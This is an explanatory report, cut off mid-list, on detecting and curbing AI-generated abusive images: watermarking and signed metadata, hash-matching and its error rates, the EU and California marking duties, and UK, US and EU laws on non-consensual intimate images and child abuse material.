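Signed metadata is a record attached to an image file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The generating software records which tool made the image, computes a code from the image's exact contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if somebody alters the image, the code no longer matches it.

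TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that C2PA makes tampering evident, but the record can still be removed. A picture without a record might be an ordinary photograph, the output of software that never wrote one, or a generated picture that has lost its record. C2PA's "durable" credentials address such losses by pairing the record with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image, which a checker can use to find a copy of the record if someone stored one elsewhere.

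A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. For the simplest kind, a separate program makes tiny changes to the pixels after the image is generated. These changes encode a string of 0s and 1s that a matching program can recover.

Developers can also train a watermark into the weights. The historical example is Stable Signature, which researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria introduced in 2023. They fine-tuned the decoder, the part of a diffusion model that expands the small grid into a full-size picture. Training reduced the sum of two quantities:

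(errors in reading the hidden bits) + λ × (visible difference from the original decoder's picture)

The number λ sets how much weight the picture's appearance gets. Every picture from the finished model carries the same hidden bits, without the user running a separate marking step.

A developer can also train a detector on photographs and generated images to tell them apart by small statistical traces, without any mark. This doesn't require image makers to cooperate, but the detector can only estimate whether an image was generated, and it may do badly on images from a model absent from its training data. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that the EU's code of practice does not yet treat this kind of detection as reliable enough.

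| Technique | Who must cooperate | What a user with the weights controls |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The generating software must write the record, websites must keep it, and viewing software must show it | Whether the software writes a record and whether the file keeps it |
| Watermark added after generation | Whoever runs the model must also run the marking program, and someone must supply a reader | Whether the marking program runs |
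| Watermark trained into the weights | The developer must add it before release, and someone must supply a reader | The weights that produce the mark |
| Detector that needs no mark | Nobody involved in making the image | The choice of model, which may be one the detector handles badly |

### How often does a watermark check go wrong?

Stable Signature hid 48 bits in each image. To check an image, a program extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the model's known string. Resizing or compressing an image can garble a few bits, so requiring all 48 to match would miss many marked images. The program instead accepts any image that reaches a chosen number of matches.

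In an unmarked image, each extracted bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss. If M is the number of matches and τ is the threshold, the probability of a false flag is:

P(M ≥ τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

Here C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 48 bits match. With a threshold of 41, the numerator is 87,825,941 patterns, out of about 281 trillion possible. The probability of wrongly flagging an unmarked image is therefore about 3.1 in 10 million, so a site that checks a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag roughly 312 of them.

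Marked images can also go undetected. Suppose that ordinary processing has damaged a picture so that the reader gets each bit right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The reader then recovers about 43 of the 48 bits on average, and some images fall short of 41. The threshold determines how the two kinds of error balance:

| Matches required | False flags per billion unmarked images | Missed images per 1,000 damaged marked images |
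|---|---|---|
| 44 | about 1 | 531 |
| 41 | 312 | 102 |
| 40 | 1,653 | 46 |
| 38 | 30,848 | 7 |
| 36 | 358,635 | fewer than 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 41 to 38 multiplies the false flags by about 99 and cuts the missed images from 102 to 7 per 1,000. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what happens to flagged images. Suppose a site receives a billion images, of which 10 million carry a damaged mark. With a threshold of 41, it misses about a million of them. With a threshold of 38, it misses about 68,000 and wrongly flags about 30,500 unmarked images, or 0.3% of everything it flags. Those errors would be acceptable for a small "made with AI" label, but not for a system that suspends accounts or tells the police that a photograph is fake.

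The calculation assumes that the bits from unmarked images behave like independent coin tosses. A reader program may produce some patterns more often than others, so its developer has to test it on many real photographs.

False flags also increase with the number of marks a site checks for. If 1,000 developers each used their own 48-bit string and a site checked every image against all of them, false flags would rise from 312 per billion images to about 312,000. Open-weight models have thousands of derivatives, so giving each one a separate mark would soon require longer strings or stricter thresholds.

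Even so, watermark checks are far more precise than most detectors can be. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of real photographs would flag 10 million of every billion.

This arithmetic doesn't help once a mark is completely gone, because decoding the image then yields random bits, as it would for any unmarked photograph. Even a threshold of 36 would catch only about 359 such images in a million, the same rate at which it wrongly flags unmarked pictures.

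### What changes when users hold the weights

On a hosted service, the operator marks every picture before the user receives it. A user can try to damage the mark but can't stop the operator from adding it. The operator can also give each picture its own number and record which account requested it.

Someone running a model on a home computer can leave out a marking program that runs after generation as easily as the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion. A mark trained into the weights is a better default, because a user who changes nothing still produces marked pictures. A mark in the decoder, like Stable Signature's, may also survive when someone uses a LoRA adapter to add a new style or face, because many of these adapters change the part of the model that removes noise and leave the decoder unchanged.

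Marks in the parts of a model that people usually fine-tune are more fragile. *SleeperMark* (2025), which proposes a watermark for text-to-image models, reports that a fine-tuned model tends to forget earlier kinds of mark as it adapts to a new task, so a mark can be lost even when nobody intends to remove it. The paper's own method tries to make the mark last longer by keeping it separate from what the model learns about the subjects it depicts.

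A watermark can survive ordinary fine-tuning more easily than a deliberate attempt to remove it. Enough fine-tuning can undo a watermark, as it can any safeguard in the weights, and one person can then share the unmarked version with many others. Casper and colleagues list the tracing of models and their use among the field's open technical problems.

New marks don't reach the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.x and other older models that people already have, either.

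Websites and victims can't check images for marks if the developer keeps the detection program private, but if anyone can use it freely, a person trying to remove a mark can find out whether the attempt worked. Someone could also add a false mark to a real photograph to make it look generated.

A mark in downloadable weights also reveals less than a hosted service's mark, because everyone downloads the same file and the mark can identify only the model, not the person who used it. Identifying the model would still help researchers, since records of abusive images rarely show which model made them. Even if many users removed the mark, researchers could use it to establish a minimum count of abusive images for each base model.

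### How many generators add marks?

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found that 19 had adequate watermarking and only four adequately labelled deepfakes.

These are percentages of systems, so they don't show what share of new pictures carried a mark. Most new pictures could have carried one at the time if the 19 systems included the most popular generators, but far fewer would have if the 19 were mainly small services. The sample also consists of systems offered to users, so it doesn't show how many of the people running models at home leave a mark switched on.

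The study appeared in March 2025, 17 months before the EU duty began to apply, so it is best read as a baseline from a period when marking was mostly voluntary. The share has probably risen since then, because large companies now have a strong legal reason to add marks.

### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marking must also be reliable, hard to damage and compatible with other systems, as far as current technology allows and with some allowance for cost.

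The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, the day a separate EU ban on generators of non-consensual sexual images took effect. A provider that fails to mark its outputs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

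Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material a user supplies. Removing scratches from an old photograph might qualify, but editing it to make the person in it look naked plainly would not.

An open-source licence doesn't remove the duty. The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law, shows that the exemption doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50.

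The more important limit is that Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, such as an app or website that produces pictures, while someone who publishes only the weights may be providing a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define the scope of the duty. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, general-purpose AI models fall outside Article 50, though the guidelines encourage providers of generative models to add marking at the model level.

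The accompanying code of practice takes a similar approach. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, to make compliance easier for companies that build on these models. The final version lets providers of standalone generative models sign up voluntarily and encourages them to add marking and detection at the model level, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

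The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that it adds no obligations beyond those in the Act, and that companies that sign may find it easier to demonstrate compliance. Garina explains that providers following the code should mark their outputs, offer a way to detect the marks, meet quality standards for both, and document their compliance. Since no single technique currently satisfies all of Article 50(2)'s requirements, the code encourages providers to combine several, such as metadata and a watermark. No benchmarks are widely accepted yet, so providers will at first rely largely on their own tests.

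Under these rules, people who work with the same open-weight model can have different duties. A company that builds an image editor around the weights and offers it in the EU under its own name is a provider, even if the editor is free, and must mark the images it produces. The developer that published the weights may only be encouraged, not required, to do so. A hobbyist who shares a derivative may also be exempt, because the Act defines supplying a system on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity".

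Someone who makes pictures for purely personal reasons has no obligations under the Act as a user, but publishing them can change this. Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes, and Garina reports that the draft guidelines could apply this to an individual who publicly shares a deepfake on a matter of public interest. A fake nude sent to a group of classmates would hardly fit that description, and its maker would be unlikely to label it anyway.

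Article 50(2) can therefore make marks of origin standard on commercial services, including those that run open-weight models, but it does little about images that people generate privately.

### California's rule for model-hosting platforms

California has gone further by placing a duty on the websites that distribute models. *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), available in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, provides that from 1 January 2027 a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative system that doesn't place the disclosures the law requires. The law defines hosting platforms to include websites that offer model weights for download, so it appears to cover Hugging Face and Civitai.

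The legislature changed the surrounding law on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The bill leaves the rule for hosting platforms as it was but changes what that rule refers to (CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure duty now applies to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, not only to producers of systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users.

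The required disclosure is hidden in the content. It must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", and follow widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible.

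The requirements on this list are hard to meet with downloadable weights. A mark like Stable Signature's is the same in every picture, so it can't record when someone made a particular one. The law lets the disclosure link to a permanent website, but an image made offline has no entry there unless the user's software creates one. Software supplied with the weights could write the missing details into the metadata, but the user can switch this off, so it is hard to call the disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove. Much will depend on how courts interpret "technically feasible" for a model that runs on the user's computer.

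The word "knowingly" also limits the duty. The law doesn't require platforms to test every model, and a platform as large as Hugging Face won't know what each one does. But a platform would struggle to claim ignorance about a well-known base model whose documentation doesn't mention marking. The rule states no exception for older models, so a strict reading could oblige platforms to withdraw many lawful models simply because their developers released them before marking became common.

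How this applies to LoRA adapters is less clear. An adapter can't generate anything on its own, so it may not count as a generative system. If it doesn't, a platform could keep hosting an adapter that weakens a base model's mark but would have to remove a complete model that has lost its mark.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the law's separate procedure for people who modify a model under licence. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. The provider doesn't have to look for such changes, so the procedure suits a business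 with a signed contract much better than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000. For producers of generative systems, large online platforms and camera makers, each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation, so 30 days would bring a penalty of $150,000. Hosting platforms aren't on that list, so one might owe much less for leaving an unmarked model online, although the law doesn't specify how to count its violations.

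The broader definition will affect small developers most. A student who publishes an image generator must now provide disclosures and a free tool for verifying them, though the law lets the student direct users to someone else's tool. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) records no opposition in June to the bill that broadened the definition, and three organisations that wanted amendments otherwise supported it.

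California also regulates platforms that spread images. From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it and avoid knowingly removing it. This should prevent some metadata from being lost by accident. From 2028, manufacturers must set new cameras and phones to embed a hidden record in photographs by default.

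Marking real photographs is a sensible response to open weights because it doesn't require people who make fakes to cooperate. It will take years to matter, since older cameras will remain in use. A genuine photograph can also lose its record of origin.

### What a label does for the person shown

Labels work best against deception. If a fabricated picture shows a politician taking a bribe, most of the damage comes from people believing it, so a reliable label removes much of the harm. A mark can also help the victim of a sexual deepfake convince an employer or a parent that the picture is false.

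That help is least likely to exist when the image was made on a private computer. If people are used to labels, a victim may even find it harder to prove that an unmarked picture is fake. Senator Josh Becker, the author of SB 1000, warned that visible labels can imply that everything unlabelled is authentic, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The bill removed the earlier requirement to offer users a visible label.

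Much of the harm of NCII doesn't depend on viewers believing the images are real. The committee's analysis describes boys who used "nudification" apps on photographs of female classmates and showed the results in the lunchroom and on the school bus. The other students might have known that the pictures were fake. A small "AI" icon in the corner would have left the girls just as exposed to ridicule, and the images would still have been made without their consent.

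A generator's mark can give moderators a clue. A sexual image that carries one and shows a recognisable person deserves prompt review. But adults also use these models to make lawful sexual images, including of themselves, and the mark is the same whether or not the image is lawful.

Child-abuse investigators have a stronger use for provenance because they need to know whether a picture is a photograph of a real child who may still be in danger. Generated images can take up time they could have spent finding real children. Companies label only a small fraction of the AI-generated files that NCMEC's staff identify, and reliable marks could help companies label more files before sending them to NCMEC.

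The images that investigators most need to sort are among the least likely to carry a mark. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. People who use them this way have a strong incentive to avoid marks, and many of the models may never have added them.

Investigators also can't safely set a file aside just because it carries a mark. An offender could forge one to make a photograph of real abuse look synthetic. Even a genuine mark doesn't mean that no child was harmed, because many generated images show real, recognisable children. The mark can help investigators decide which files to examine first, but they still have to find out who the child is.

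The most urgent need for the person in a picture is usually to stop it from spreading. A website can do that without knowing whether AI made the picture, as long as it can recognise the picture when somebody uploads it again.

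## What can hash-matching catch when every image is new?

Hash-matching catches copies of images that have already been listed. Once an abusive image is on a shared list, any site that checks the list can block it, whether it came from a camera or a model. But the method can't detect an image that nobody has listed, and someone with an open-weight model can make a new one in seconds. How much hash-matching helps a victim depends on how much of the harm comes from the same image being shared again.

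### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short code computed from a file. With an exact (cryptographic) hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. But many sites compress pictures on upload, which changes the hash even if nobody can see the difference.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK's communications regulator, gives a simplified example. A program turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of 5 by 5 squares. It then gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average. The example picture produces this hash:

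01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Suppose someone reposts the picture with slightly different lighting, and the program now computes:

01000 01**1**10 01010 01111 1101**0**

The two strings differ in 2 of 25 places. If the site accepts up to 3 differences, it treats the second picture as a copy of the first.

Short hashes like these would be useless on a real site. If each bit of an unrelated picture's hash had a 50% chance of matching, about 1 picture in 12,800 would differ from a given hash by three bits or fewer. A site comparing uploads with a list of 3 million hashes would find over 200 chance matches for every picture.

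Real systems use longer codes. PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash from Meta, has 256 bits. It breaks a shrunken grey copy of the picture into 256 wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and records whether each is stronger than the median. Sites usually count two pictures as a match if they differ in no more than 31 bits, or 12%, the same proportion as 3 in 25. If each bit were a coin toss, the chance of two unrelated pictures matching would be about 1 in 10³⁷. That is too small to explain false matches, which come from pictures with a similar layout.

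Perceptual hashing compares whole pictures, not the people or things in them. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger shouldn't match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Likewise, a second fake nude of the same woman in another pose shouldn't match the first.

### One image, from creation to blocking

Imagine that a man makes a fake nude of a colleague on his home computer.

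1. He generates the picture. No site is involved, so nobody computes a hash.
2. He posts it on a social network. The network compares its hash with a list and finds nothing, because nobody has listed the picture.
3. Other people look at it, save it and repost it elsewhere.
4. The woman learns about it and reports it to the network, or makes a hash of it herself and submits that to a list.
5. The organisation that runs the list passes the hash to participating sites.
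6. Those sites compare it with new uploads, and ideally with pictures they already hold, and remove the copies.

A new picture gets past the check at step 2 however good the technology is. The main exception is when the person shown has the picture before anyone publishes it, for instance because a blackmailer sent it as a threat, and can add its hash to the list first. This helps more with genuine intimate photographs, which the person shown often has, than with deepfakes, which they may not know exist.

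After step 6, the man can also go back to step 1. He still has the model, and a different picture will get through just as the first one did.

Victims do much of the work in this process. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one critic described traumatised people who are "expected to find images of themselves" and then face a prolonged removal and investigation.

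### What share of viewings can a list prevent?

A rough formula shows what matters:

share of viewings prevented = s × a × m

The share of a picture's viewings that the hash list would prevent is s × a × m, where s is the share of viewings that would take place on participating sites, a is the share of those that would come after the picture is on the list, and m is the share of those later viewings that involve copies the sites can match. With invented figures of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the list would prevent about 38% of viewings (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.38).

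Open weights reduce this figure mainly by increasing the number of pictures. Suppose the man posts ten different fakes, each of which would get the same number of views, and his colleague finds and lists four of them. The list then prevents only 15% of all views, although the technology works as well as before.

Removal speed also matters, but how much depends on how people share the picture. The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, the international network of hotlines for reporting CSAM, gives removal times of up to 41 days, or as little as 1.4 days where the network has a local member. The table below shows the effect such delays would have for pictures that lose their audience at different rates, assuming that views decline steadily and halve over each period in the first column.

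| Time for viewings to halve (invented) | Viewings still to come after 1.4 days | After 2 days | After 41 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 38% | 25% | almost none |
| 10 days | 91% | 87% | 6% |
| 100 days | 99% | 99% | 75% |

A fake image that spreads through a school in one day does most of its damage before even a fast system can respond. Hash-matching is much more useful for an image that people would otherwise keep sharing for years, which is a common experience for victims of child sexual abuse.

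### Who runs the lists?

Four lists matter most here. Two contain hashes of material that specialists have examined, and two let people list pictures of themselves.

| List | Run by | What it covers | Who supplies the hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's hash list | NCMEC, the US child-protection centre | CSAM | Organisations that have reviewed the material |
| Take It Down | NCMEC | Intimate images of people under 18 when the image was made | The person shown |
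| IWF Hash List | The Internet Watch Foundation | CSAM | IWF analysts |
| StopNCII | SWGfL, a British online-safety charity | Intimate images of adults | The person shown |

NCMEC's Take It Down service is older than the American TAKE IT DOWN Act and separate from it.

The IWF's *All-time hash data* records 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025. Analysts assessed 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 of them to the list. The IWF also sends its data to the UK police's database of child abuse images for investigators to use.

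The IWF's hash list has more entries than distinct pictures, because slightly different copies of one photograph can each have an entry. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that the list works by matching hashes directly, and that altering one pixel gives an image its own hash.

AI-generated material is still a small part of this work. Even if analysts had added every AI-generated image and video they identified in 2025 to the list, these would have made up about 2.5% of the year's new hashes. The list probably blocks mostly photographic material, and the existence of image models doesn't make it less useful for that.

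Because adults are reluctant to send intimate pictures to strangers, StopNCII computes the hash on the person's own device. According to SWGfL, the picture never leaves the device, and participating platforms receive only the hash. The drawback is that nobody at StopNCII can check what the picture shows.

A hash list helps only on sites that use it, and some countries host far more of this material than others. According to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content*, the EU hosted most of the material that the IWF acted on in 2025, while the UK accounted for 951 web addresses, or 0.30%. The IWF credits the UK's low share to a stronger removal system and closer cooperation. It warns that material on a few busy sites in slower jurisdictions stays available for longer, which gives people more time to copy it.

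### False matches

As with watermark checks, a looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Suppose a site receives 100 million pictures a day, of which 200 are copies of listed images. If its system catches 90% of the copies and wrongly matches one in a million of the other pictures, it flags 180 copies and about 100 innocent pictures, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. A few moderators could review 280 pictures a day, but automatically suspending every flagged account would be unfair.

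Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review of intimate image matches when a provider sets its system to catch as many copies as possible or uses unverified hashes. A provider can reduce the review if it has good evidence that the system is accurate and a delay would leave a victim exposed. The guidance sets no target error rate.

Someone could also misuse a system that accepts unverified hashes by submitting the hash of a lawful picture, such as an embarrassing photograph of a politician, to make sites remove it. A moderator can stop this by looking at the first match, but if the picture really is intimate, a stranger will have seen it.

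### Finding images that nobody has listed

A classifier is a program trained to judge what an image shows, so it can flag images nobody has seen before. It could catch a generated abuse image at step 2, and a reviewer who confirmed the result could add the image's hash to a list straight away.

*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom's rules of 16 November require large platforms to use detection tools against CSAM, but only on content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom dropped a similar plan for fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images.

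Errors are a bigger problem for classifiers than for hash-matching. Suppose people post 10 million pictures on a site in one day, and 100 of them are new CSAM. A classifier that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. To produce as many correct flags as wrong ones, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 110,000. The wrong flags might include parents' pictures of their children at the beach, and a false accusation can do serious harm even if the company later withdraws it.

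These rates are invented. Real rates depend on the threshold and on the pictures people post, so a developer's result on a test collection may not hold on a particular site. Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use a tool, but only if the tool meets the UK's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force only in September 2026, and as of mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them, according to Martin.

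Classifiers offer much less help to adults, because they can detect nudity but not a lack of consent. A site that bans all nudity can enforce the ban with a classifier, but a site that allows lawful adult material still needs a report, a listed hash or other evidence about the person shown. Newly generated images of adults are therefore the hardest for platforms to catch.

### Private and encrypted channels

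End-to-end encryption scrambles a picture on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. The messaging company therefore cannot compare the picture with a list of known hashes. A group that generates images at home and exchanges them this way may never encounter a hash check.

Client-side scanning would check images against the hash list on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Supporters consider it the only way to find CSAM exchanged on encrypted services. Security researchers and privacy campaigners respond that it defeats the purpose of encryption. Users would also have to trust a list they can't inspect, because the images behind it are illegal to view. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after criticism.

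Ofcom told campaigners in November that it has no power to regulate devices under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. For encrypted services, its rules instead let a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report, which Ofcom acknowledged may interfere significantly with privacy. This method could catch a group that advertises itself, but not one with a bland name and a picture of a landscape.

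Even a scanner on every phone would miss newly generated images if it only compared hashes against a list of known images, just as hash-matching on a public website does.

### Screening training data

Developers can also use hash lists to screen training data before they train a model. The need for this became clear in December 2023, when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion links to captioned images on the web. Stability AI had used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

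The researchers couldn't lawfully browse for abuse images, so they used the collection's safety scores to select suspicious links, ran the pictures through a hash-matching service and asked child-protection specialists to verify the results. They identified more than 3,200 suspected entries, and the outside checks confirmed over 1,000. Some links no longer worked, so the original number may have been higher.

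LAION, the German non-profit that published the collection, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other organisations. Fewer than one in 2 million links were removed, too few to find by looking through samples.

Companies now screen at least some of their training data and report the CSAM they find to NCMEC. Each match keeps a picture of a real child's abuse out of a training run, which is worth doing regardless of how it affects the finished model.

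Using hash-matching to clean training data has a limited effect, because a hash list removes only material that someone has already identified. A model trained on filtered data can also still combine harmless things it has learned into harmful images. Cleaning LAION-5B also did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.x that people already had.

### Hashes of model files

Platforms can compute exact hashes of models and adapters as easily as of pictures. If Civitai removes an adapter and someone uploads the identical file to Hugging Face under a generic name, the hash stays the same. Common exact hashes are 32 bytes long, so a list covering the 50,000 models of real people that Civitai deleted in 2025 would be about 1.6 megabytes.

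Such a list could have blocked unaltered copies on Hugging Face without anyone running the models or guessing their purpose. Civitai's new check for duplicate uploads shows this is practical.

Hash-matching has the same weakness with model files as with pictures, but it is more severe. Any change to a model file gives it a new exact hash, even if the change has no visible effect on the pictures the model makes. Training a new adapter on the same photographs also produces a different file. Perceptual hashes can still match a picture after small changes, but platforms have no equally well-established equivalent for models. They could compare weights directly, but they would then need to tell disguised copies from the many legitimate derivatives that share most of their weights with a common base model.

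No shared list of abusive model files appears to be in public use. To create one, platforms would have to agree on what belongs in it. Models made for CSAM would be the obvious place to start, since no legitimate platform wants them. Models of real adults would be harder to agree on, because Civitai bans them all while other sites may allow some. A shared list would work best against the bulk reuploading that followed Civitai's ban, because the archivists wanted to preserve the original files.

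### The American 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms in the United States to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images, and to remove the image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the covered platforms broadly as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content.

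An exact hash finds identical files, but a cropped or compressed copy might need a perceptual hash, and a platform could argue that such a copy isn't "identical" and so falls outside the duty. The duty also begins with a request about a published image, so it doesn't require a platform to consult StopNCII or block a picture before anyone has complained about it.

A platform that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 100 requests would cost about $5.3 million, which would hurt a small forum much more than a large social network.

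Enforcement so far has consisted mostly of warnings. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported in May that the FTC had sent letters telling the sites to comply immediately or face legal action. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints from people whose takedown requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform by then. The rule had been in force for only four months, so this record is weak evidence of how strictly the agency will apply it.

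Short deadlines put lawful speech at risk. A small site may find it safer to delete a picture than to check whether a complaint is true, and people may exploit this to remove lawful images they dislike.

### The British rule and the planned register

The UK's 48-hour rule, in section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect on 29 June 2026. It covers search engines as well as sites where users share content. After a report, a provider must take down the picture and anything else it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". This wording suits perceptual hashes better than the American wording does, since a cropped copy is substantially the same picture. But the rule applies only to copies that the provider identifies, so a provider that searches more thoroughly may take on more work.

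Only the subject of the picture, or someone acting for them, can report it, and they must declare that the report is truthful and made in good faith. The provider can refuse if it considers the picture not to be a non-consensual intimate image or believes the report comes from someone else. Anyone who disagrees with a refusal can use a faster complaints procedure. These conditions offer some protection against false reports, but the provider still has to decide quickly.

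Britain also expects platforms to act before anyone reports an image. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, published in May, recommended that certain services use a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's. The government's *Explanatory memorandum* specifies perceptual matching. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until the end of the month to have hash-matching in place or show that they had an equally effective alternative. It opened a programme to monitor their progress and can fine companies that break their legal duties up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue.

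This should raise s in the earlier formula, because a hash on the list will reach more of the sites where people might see the picture. The new rules of 16 November extend this to pornography sites, which must check for known CSAM, according to the UK culture department's announcement *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026).

A national register would go further. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers must designate an organisation, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about non-consensual intimate images. After an evaluation, ministers could also require companies to share their hashes with the register. One successful report could then protect someone on many sites, even if she hasn't found every copy or heard of StopNCII. Until ministers use that power, a site can remove a picture within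 48 hours without sharing its hash.

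## Whom does criminal law reach?

Criminal law reaches people who share abusive images far more often than people who make them at home and keep them. The law usually punishes making, possessing and sharing images that show a child, but many legal systems punish only sharing when the image shows an adult. Britain now also punishes people who make or supply tools for making such images.

### Four acts

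Suppose a man trains an adapter on photographs of a colleague, uses it to make a fake nude, keeps the picture for a month and then posts it. Whether it is a crime to make the tool, make the image, possess it or share it depends in each case on where he lives and whether his colleague is an adult.

| Act | England and Wales | Main US federal statutes | Minimum under EU directives |
|---|---|---|---|
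| Making an image of an adult | Crime | No offence | Crime only if the maker then publishes it |
| Possessing it | No general offence | No offence | No duty to punish |
| Sharing it | Crime | Crime under certain conditions | Crime if publication is likely to cause serious harm |
| Making or supplying the tool | Crime since June 2026 | No specific offence | No duty to punish |
| Making an image of a child | Crime | Crime if it shows an identifiable real child or is obscene | Crime, with an optional exception for private use |
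| Possessing it | Crime | As for making, but one appeals court protects some possession at home | As for making |
| Sharing it | Crime | As for making | Crime |
| Making, supplying or possessing the tool | Offence enacted, but not in force in late August 2026 | No specific offence | No duty to punish |

In England and Wales, it is a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A person who commissions such an image can therefore be guilty without using a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* dates these offences to 6 February 2026.

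The EU's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a lower minimum, which member states have until June 2027 to put into national law. They must punish anyone who fabricates an image of a person engaged in sexually explicit activities and makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

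This wording does not cover someone who makes pictures only for himself, and perhaps not someone who sends a picture to a single friend. It is also unclear whether the directive covers a fake nude that shows no sexual act, because it mentions intimate parts in its rule on genuine images but not in its rule on fabricated ones. Member states can pass stricter laws.

A 2011 EU directive covers realistic sexual images of children. It lets member states exempt people who make and keep such images purely for private use, provided they used no material showing a real child and there is no risk of the images spreading. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2024.

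### Britain's offences for image generators

Making, possessing and sharing AI-generated CSAM were already crimes in Britain, but possessing a model tuned to produce it was not. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train models on abuse images or on a particular child's likeness and sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

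Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to close this gap. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a complete model, a LoRA adapter or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

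Someone accused of possession has a defence if they were sent the generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator also has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a generator. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, and a separate exemption covers internet companies that unknowingly store users' files.

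The parallel offence for adults, in section 99, covers generators of "purported intimate images", meaning fabricated pictures that look like photographs of a real adult in an intimate state. It differs in several ways:

- It covers making, adapting and supplying a generator, but not possessing one.
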